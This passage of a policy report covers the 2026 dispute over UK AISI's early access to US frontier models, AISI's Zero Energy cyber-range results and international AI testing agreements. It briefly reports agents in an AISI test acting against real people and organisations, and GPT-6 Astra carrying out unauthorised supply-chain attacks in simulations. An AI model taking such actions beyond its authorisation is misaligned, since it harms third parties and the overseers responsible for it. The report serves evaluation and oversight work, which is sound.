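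The reports do not make clear whether this policy is also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that Anthropic did so because of the US request. If so, the request must have reached Anthropic by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" and Anthropic's statement about coordinating with the government are both consistent with that account. But Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, and it declined to comment to Politico.

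The timing embarrassed the British government because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had used that week's trip to the UN to pitch AISI for a leading role in international AI safety. The April 2024 agreement on sharing access to models had not protected the institute. According to Business Standard, officials in London played down the damage and told Bloomberg the two countries were working closely together.

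### What the reversal restored

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again give AISI models before release without falling out with the White House. According to LBC, the newspaper credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about it.

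Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's story to the *Telegraph*'s. If the request was also why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, the restriction lasted at least 40 days, from 1 September to 11 October.

AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, so early access to OpenAI's models did resume. There is no comparable public evidence that Anthropic resumed access. The Reuters report covers only what the administration would now tolerate, and it does not mention delivery of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. AISI's October investigation concerned Mythos 5, the model from June. Its December results covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test other companies' models "in the future". AISI may have received the withheld models privately, but neither side has published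 any terms. The end of the US request allowed Anthropic to share its models with AISI but did not require it to.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's December results are the best recent example of what testing access can produce. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security company SpecterOps.

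Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for the administrator, and automated malware protection. Its internal traffic is signed or encrypted. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

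To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential for the administrator's account in the research section. AISI told each model the goal but gave no hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* adds the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
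|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra and typically needed little more than a third of the time and two-fifths of the money.

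AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told the *Guardian*, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during the year, but the models still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Its testers also saw behaviour that no earlier range had produced. The models treated the network as a research problem, devised experiments and built their own tools.

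### How much the result proves

The test was easier than a real attack for several reasons. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do with Astra. No security staff watched the network or responded to alarms, so the test could not measure whether the models would avoid detection. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards.

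The most awkward problem was a mistake in a router's settings, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had intended them to break in from outside, and its review missed the error. The results therefore show what the models can do after gaining a foothold in a network, but show much less about how they would gain one. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

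The network was also small and, unlike most real ones, had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. These differences don't clearly make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. A real company has more to defend and usually more mistakes to exploit, but it may have staff who notice an attack that lasts 15 hours.

The test may understate the danger in other respects. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. The institute expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

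Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to install urgent fixes on exposed systems within hours.

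Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag four to six months behind closed models. GPT-6 Astra launched in early September, so open-weight models would catch up with it between January and March. The lag gives British organisations some warning before attackers get such a model, but that warning depends on AISI having first tested the closed model with its safeguards off.

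An independent test can also confirm or complicate the company's own assessment. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the Critical level of its cyber risk scale, and AISI's result supports that rating. In September, Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, had found more mixed results on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. AISI then found that the same model could solve a hardened network every time. The results are compatible because finding new flaws in real products is a different task from moving through a simulated company, and together they give a fuller picture of what Astra can do.

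### Whether the US should go first

The official's reason for the request is serious, since the US government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before other states can use the model to search for the same flaws. That argument is strongest against defensive access. It applies less to AISI's range tests, which use simulated networks, so finding that Astra can break into Zero Energy does not reveal a weakness in any US government department.

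But AISI is part of a government, and Washington may suspect that a model supplied for testing will also be used for other purposes. Another reason for caution, which the official did not raise with Politico, is that AISI often works with models whose safeguards are off, and agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Each additional tester adds another place where this can happen. AISI has since changed its procedures. It ran Zero Energy without an internet connection and monitored the models' actions separately. American companies had similar accidents in 2026, so the risk is a reason to demand secure testing everywhere, including in the United States.

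A British test need not delay an American one. AISI's session with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, while President Trump's June order provides for up to 30 days of early access for the US government. The two governments could test at the same time, or AISI could follow in the last week, if the company kept the launch date open until both had finished. The September request did real harm only if it delayed AISI's tests until after the launch.

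Politico's report suggests that this had happened. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had been on sale for two days when the report appeared, so anyone could already look for ways around their safeguards. AISI could do the same as a customer, but attackers could already exploit any weakness it found. In the meantime, the public had to rely more on the companies' own tests.

The US government also loses something, because its own testing centre, CAISI, has far less money than AISI. In July the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A second group of testers can catch the first group's mistakes, and the router error in Zero Energy shows that even well-resourced testers make them.

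AISI's independence has limits because it relies on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Its record in September is reassuring, however. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave AISI another model to test in November.

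On balance, the security argument justifies an American head start of days or weeks, but it does little to justify denying AISI access until a model is on sale, especially when the company offers a version of that model worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

### Making AISI less dependent on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, think AISI should prepare for a time when it can no longer count on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and work as claimed. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, is a useful starting point, and several other national institutes and independent testers use it. If Inspect became the standard tool, new testing firms would have lower costs and AISI would keep some influence over how the field measures models.

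They also propose that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. The government estimated in 2025 that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, up from a little over £1 billion now. The government is promoting the industry, so its estimate deserves some scepticism.

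This plan would make AISI more useful in Britain, and much of the work would not need early access. A certified firm could examine an AI system a hospital had already bought, with the safeguards and settings the hospital uses. But the firm would know no more about an unreleased model than any other customer, and it could not switch off the safeguards without the developer's help. AISI would also need a wider mandate from ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset.

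Their second proposal is research on verification, meaning ways to check that companies and states keep their promises about AI, and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They suggest that AISI do this with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, and see AISI as well placed because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These methods could eventually reduce the need to trust a company's account of its own models. However, a company would still have to let somebody apply them, so for the next few years they are a supplement to testing access.

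On 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph* reported the reversal, AISI published a post on technical best practice for frontier AI developers. It sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry. A company could adopt good practices without giving AISI access to a model, and they would then cover every model it makes, including those AISI never sees. But the practices would be voluntary, and without access AISI would find it hard to tell whether companies had followed them.

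AISI has the most independence with open-weight models, since it needs nobody's permission to test them. It has compared their hacking skills with those of closed models, and in October it published a study of safeguards in open biological models. But tests of open models come too late to stand in for tests of closed ones. If open models trail by several months, AISI would have to wait until spring 2027 to learn from them roughly what Astra could do in autumn 2026.

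Parliament could instead give the institute the right to test models before they go on sale in Britain. That would help with products such as Fable 5.1, whose makers want British customers, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to organisations in the United States.

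## Other countries' AI safety institutes and their joint work

British testers lost early access to some American models for several weeks in the autumn of 2026. The institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia and continental Europe already had little early access, and there is no public evidence that any of them has tested an American frontier model before its release. But they have run tests together since 2024, mostly on models that anyone could obtain.

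### The institutes and their powers

Most of these bodies do research, publish guidance and run tests. Only the EU's AI Office enforces a law that applies to the makers of AI models.

- Japan's institute opened in February 2024 and publishes guides to evaluating AI systems. OpenAI already had a security partnership in Japan when it signed one with South Korea in June 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).
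- South Korea's institute is part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It has agreed to work with both OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Singapore's institute has helped to lead all of the international network's joint tests. It also studies how to test a complete AI system, including the tools and data around a model.
- The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US centre. It pays outside researchers and runs projects for the government. Canada gave it C$50 million over five years, and it has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025).
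- Australia has contributed to the joint tests through researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, and has an agreement on AI safety with Canada.
- France's institute, INESIA, is a federation of four public bodies, including the national cyber agency. At its launch in January 2025 it had no legal status of its own and was to give mainly advisory opinions, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025).
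- India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, but it does not belong to the network.
- The European Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the network and tests models itself.

France and Germany want to give the EU's AI Office more expertise. In July 2026 they agreed that France's INESIA and a new German institute would coordinate their evaluations of advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) notes that their declaration did not specify any projects or funding.

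### What the company agreements provide

South Korea's AI safety institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June 2026, and the science ministry announced one with Anthropic the next day. Anthropic and the institute are to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents, including the risk of misuse in Korean, according to Asia Today's *글로벌 AI 안전 동맹 추진”…앤트로픽과 ‘맞손’ 잡은 과기부* (2026). They also plan to share information quickly about software flaws, including those in the financial sector. The ministry already had a similar arrangement with Google DeepMind, according to 김's *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (2026).

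The US export order of 12 June was still in force when the ministry announced the Anthropic agreement, so a Korean tester could not have used Fable 5 that week, regardless of the memorandum's terms. The reported terms cover cooperation on evaluation and do not mention access before release.

In April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the country's AI safety institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This followed a February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The protocols can help the institute judge how OpenAI deals with dangerous users, but they are much less useful for finding out what its next model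 will be able to do.

Canada and South Korea also joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but through their cyber agencies, which received access for defensive use only. Solomon confirmed on 2 June that the Canadian government had access to Mythos through its cyber security centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). South Korea's science ministry confirmed a day later that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Neither report mentions the country's safety institute.

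The American centre has had far more access to models. By spring 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, Kelly reported, citing a letter by AISI's director. This excluded every institute listed above, including those in countries with an Anthropic agreement.

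### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. They had agreed on the plan at a summit in Seoul that May. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations and said they hoped to begin a new phase of cooperation on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

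The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch. NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. Canada and Australia lead that research, and the network published an agenda for it in July 2025. Members met in Vancouver the same month and made decisions about the network's priorities and governance.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names that year. A narrower focus on measurement may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.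 The US government continued to take part and published the network's shared positions on automated testing in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

All ten founders were still members in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide, which explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and get the best performance from a model. The guide is mainly for independent testers, and the members plan further guidance, especially on AI agents.

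The network's members have unequal resources. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, suggested joint funding to set up a secretariat and help poorer members take part. Kenya, for example, has languages and local knowledge that the larger institutes lack, but running a large model many thousands of times costs money.

### The joint tests

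The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B shortly before the San Francisco meeting in 2024. The teams tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it made up facts when answering from a given text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept". Its purpose was to work out how institutes in different countries could test the same model, not to judge whether Llama was safe.

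In February 2025 the network published a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. The teams found that the safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that the AI judge's reliability also varied by language.

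A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams ran both open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and focused on how to test agents rather than comparing the models.

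In the exercise, agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) lists possible causes, such as agents misunderstanding privacy norms or who would read the result, or making up information. Automated and human graders could also disagree about whether an agent had done wrong.

Singapore and South Korea followed this with a test of their own in 2026. They designed more realistic tasks and tools to see whether agents leak data during routine work. For example, an agent preparing a letter to one customer may include a detail from another customer's file. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that both institutes also learned about running tests with several partners.

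The United States led the first exercise but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third. The Singapore institute later wrote that nine other members took part in the third, a count that would have to include the United States, so the record is not entirely clear. If the United States did not take part in either, the other institutes worked without the member that has the best access to unreleased models.

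Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises, and none of the three exercises is reported to have involved an unreleased model. Joint work has therefore gone furthest on models that institutes could test without permission from a company or the US government. The two publicly known joint tests of unreleased models, both from 2024, involved only the British and American institutes.

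Open models were probably chosen partly for access and partly to make results comparable. Nine teams comparing their methods need to know that differences in the results come from the methods. Every team can run an identical copy of an open-weight model, while a company may update a hosted model halfway through the exercise. An open model was therefore the sensible choice for a pilot, even if Anthropic or OpenAI would have offered something newer. The need for comparability explains the early exercises better than it explains why the network has reported no joint test of an unreleased model in the two years since.

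### Work that needs no early access

Once a closed model is on sale, an institute can test it as a paying customer. This testing is most useful in areas the developer has not examined closely. The second exercise suggests that good results in English do not guarantee good results in Telugu, so an institute with native speakers may find problems the developer missed. If the model is hosted, the developer can then fix it for all users within days.

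Institutes can study open-weight models most freely, but finding a flaw after release is less useful for these models because the maker cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Institutes can still use the finding to warn hospitals or banks about what attackers may now be able to do.

Much of the other work concerns methods. Institutes can already share AISI's Inspect software, and AISI has added an engineering playbook. INESIA's contribution to the network's guidance deals with shortages of staff, money and computing power. It advises testers to decide first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if they find something worth pursuing. A small institute would do better to follow this advice than to try to copy AISI's whole programme.

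Institutes can also study incidents and how organisations use AI, as Canada's institute did when it examined OpenAI's protocols. A ministry that buys an AI assistant needs to know whether the assistant leaks citizens' data when it runs with the ministry's own files and settings. The ministry could not have learned this from a test of the unreleased model in California or London.

But none of this lets an institute warn its government before a dangerous model goes on sale, or test a closed model with its safeguards off.

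### Whether one institute's result could serve the others

The obvious solution is for one trusted institute to test a model and share its findings with the rest. Britain's AI minister confirmed on 12 October 2026 that AISI would keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. If AISI could pass on what it finds, the other members would learn about the risks without each needing a copy of the model or an agreement with its developer, and the companies would deal with fewer testers.

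By sharing its results, AISI could save the Korean institute most of the work of measuring models' hacking skills, because a model that can take over a simulated Windows network in London can presumably do so in Seoul. Korea would still need to test the safeguards itself, since a refusal that holds in English may fail in Korean.

The others would also need enough detail to judge the result. The Canadian institute explains in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) that a score alone is easy to misread. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. Testers should also report the model's version and settings, the scoring method and any conflict of interest.

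The Canadian guidance recommends openness by default, with exceptions for material that could help an attacker. Questions and answers about making weapons should stay private, as should jailbreak methods and some test questions that developers might otherwise train their models on. But it says testers could securely send details of a jailbreak to the developer or to government institutions, such as the network's members. So at least one member has no objection in principle to sharing even sensitive results within the network.

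The developer might object to AISI sharing its findings with other institutes. A company that hands over an unreleased model reveals its capabilities and perhaps its launch date. Both are commercially valuable, so the company has good reason to insist that the tester keep them confidential. It is not publicly known whether AISI's terms with Anthropic or OpenAI allow it to tell Japan or Kenya about a finding before launch. Even if they do, AISI might hesitate, because the developer could withhold its next model if another institute leaked the information.

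The US government may have its own objection to sharing, as its September request to the companies suggests. An official who wants a head start for American systems would probably not want a British report to reach nine other network members first. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) weighs the benefits and risks of sharing with the network and stresses that the factors behind such decisions change over time. In 2026, for example, information that AISI could safely share in August might have caused a diplomatic problem in late September.

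Sharing sensitive information may be easier in a smaller group. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security and promised to exchange information regularly about the capabilities and risks of frontier models. They plan to share sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Those channels have rules for handling secrets, which a network of technical institutes may lack. But only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU would need another channel.

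Signatories of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. The repository would help institutes compare a released model with its rivals, but it would presumably exclude the details of a working jailbreak or a model's help with a pathogen. The signatories' plans for a common evaluation framework draw on the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The declaration is not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

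## What the international agreements promise, and how they split

The Paris Call is one of the latest in a series of international texts on advanced AI that began in November 2023. None of the summit declarations or G7 statements in the series promises a foreign government access to a model. The nearest thing is a small group's 2023 plan to share test results with the countries where a model goes on sale. Washington therefore broke no clause in these texts when ENISA had to wait for Mythos 5 and AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1.

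### Bletchley and the sharing of test results

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says developers have a particularly strong responsibility to make their systems safe, including by testing them, but only encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments set themselves an agenda of shared research and national policies, which they accepted might differ, but no country offered to let another examine a model.

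On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further. Meeting with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, they agreed on a statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government published as chair. In it, each government recognises a growing role in seeing that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release, and may work with other governments on this "as appropriate". The governments also plan to share the outcomes with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so safely and securely.

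Under this plan, the US government would be responsible for testing a model like Mythos 5, and Germany would get, at best, a report. The report could be valuable, but German officials could not use it to scan their own networks or check whether the testers had missed something. On a strict reading of the plan's condition about deployment, no foreign government would have been due a report on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released it only to organisations in the United States.

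Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers also agreed during the summit to let AISI test their models before release, a promise that does not appear in this statement. It adds that three of the four had reportedly not done so by late April 2024. This was closer to a promise of access than anything the governments signed, but it was made by companies and concerned one institute.

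### Seoul and the "home government"

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit and to set thresholds in it beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stressed that the signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, now called Z.ai, and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

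Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should also share details they do not publish with "trusted actors", including their "home governments", as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered. When they assess risk, companies should also consider outside evaluations, for instance by independent testers, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

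Nine of the 16 original signatories have their headquarters in the United States. The other seven are in Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so only six countries are home to any of them. Britain, which co-hosted the summit, is not one of them, although Google's subsidiary DeepMind is in London.

Anthropic and OpenAI's home government is the US government. Under the Seoul commitments, they may share information with AISI as a trusted actor or as a body that the US government deems appropriate, but AISI has no right to receive it. The White House's request in September 2026 that both companies make AISI wait therefore did not contradict the commitments. Companies may share more widely, and several have, but the commitments don't require them to involve any foreign institute.

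Governments signed their own texts in Seoul, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, under which steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, again "as appropriate". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised their role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own jurisdictions, and planned to share test datasets and good practice through their institutes. China signed neither the statement of intent nor the ministers' text.

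The ministers also hoped to develop proposals on when a model's risks become severe, in time for the next summit in France.

### Paris and New Delhi

That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The statement mainly covers wider access to AI in poorer countries, open models, jobs, energy and avoiding "market concentration". On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not mention thresholds or testing frontier models.

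The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. A government can use these to argue its case or get advice, but neither gives it a model to test. According to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits did. The statement would therefore not apply to a defence ministry that wanted Mythos for military networks.

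The fourth summit met in New Delhi in February 2026, less than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as supporters, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "frontier" or "safety".

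It does discuss access, but to "AI resources" in general. The countries take note of a non-binding charter meant to help every country get the basic resources to develop and use AI. They also recognise a shared platform of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A small state could use the platform to test a model it already had, but it would need the developer's permission to get a restricted one.

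In New Delhi, companies also pledged to help produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, and to improve the evaluation of models in neglected languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that participants keep flexibility in their choice of tools and evaluation methods. The language pledge could be useful to the safety institutes, which had found that safeguards hold up better in some languages than in others. But its described aim is better performance for diverse populations, not testing for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to attack a power grid.

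### The G7 at Evian

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had also been focusing on economic uses of AI. At their June 2025 summit in Canada, its leaders pledged to coordinate AI adoption to support growth and improve public services, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*.

A year later they could hardly avoid the question of access, because their summit in Evian, France, opened on 15 June 2026, three days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Commerce Secretary Lutnick around the opening dinner, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing diplomatic sources quoted by Reuters. The partners could be countries or companies, and would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences.

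European leaders appealed to American self-interest. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if customers feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed to the links between the European and American financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Macron thought it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the risks of frontier models, but called the order "strictly nationalist", WGAU reported.

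The summit ended without an agreement on access. Clubic also reports that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. The leaders did adopt a plan for finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The plan is in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026), which is mainly about the world economy. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders also asked the G7's existing group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate".

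At his closing press conference, Macron described a more ambitious plan for a platform on which a number of democracies would agree on common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about the security risks (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Ministers were to finish the work in September. He presented this as agreed, but none of the nine statements he listed from the summit is about access to AI models.

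### The texts compared

The table covers the main texts and the White House Accord of September 2026. In the last column, "none" means the signatories set up no procedure for checking whether anyone keeps the promise.

| Text and date | Signatories | US position | On testing or sharing models | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Signed | Encourages developers to test and to be open about their plans | None |
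| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Took part | Governments see to outside tests of models developed at home and plan to share results with countries of deployment | None |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Possible sharing of information about models | None; an intention to report progress |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Outside evaluation of models developed at home; exchange of test datasets | None |
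| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Most signatories are American companies | Companies assess risks and share details with trusted actors, including home governments | Companies publish their own frameworks and report on them |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Nothing on testing frontier models | None |
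| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Voluntary platform of tools and benchmarks | None |
| New Delhi company pledges, February 2026 | Frontier AI companies and Indian developers | American companies took part | Evaluations in more languages; evidence on use | None reported |
| G7 statement on growth, June 2026 | G7 leaders | Adopted | Assessment of economic effects; sharing of information among cyber experts | None reported |
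| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six US companies | Leads it | Internal controls and audits; nothing reported on foreign access | Auditors hired by the companies; reviews by board committees |

Of the agreements between governments covered so far, only the one Britain and the United States made for their institutes in April 2024 includes access to models.

People who complain that international cooperation on AI is fragmenting may mean that states are walking away, that promises are shrinking or turning to other subjects, or that too many forums are competing. The table supports these complaints to very different degrees.

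### States that refuse to sign

The lists of signatories have grown, which suggests that states are not abandoning the summits. The number of countries fell by one between Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' statement, then rose to 58 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi. The New Delhi count was provisional. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries when the declaration appeared, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 countries and international organisations together.

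The Paris declaration is the clearest case of refusal. Six of the countries at Bletchley are missing from its list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. All except Türkiye appear on the New Delhi list a year later. China signed at Bletchley and skipped the Seoul texts, but supported the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

The two largest AI powers have each stayed out at least once and later come back. The American refusal in Paris mattered more than the others because US companies make most frontier models, and a promise about those models means little unless the government that can block their export joins it. The United States signed again in New Delhi, but this did nothing for access. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) treats the signature as a sign of a general move towards voluntary measures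 and faster innovation. Signing such a text in February was therefore consistent with the administration's decision to bar foreigners from two models in June.

### Weaker promises and new subjects

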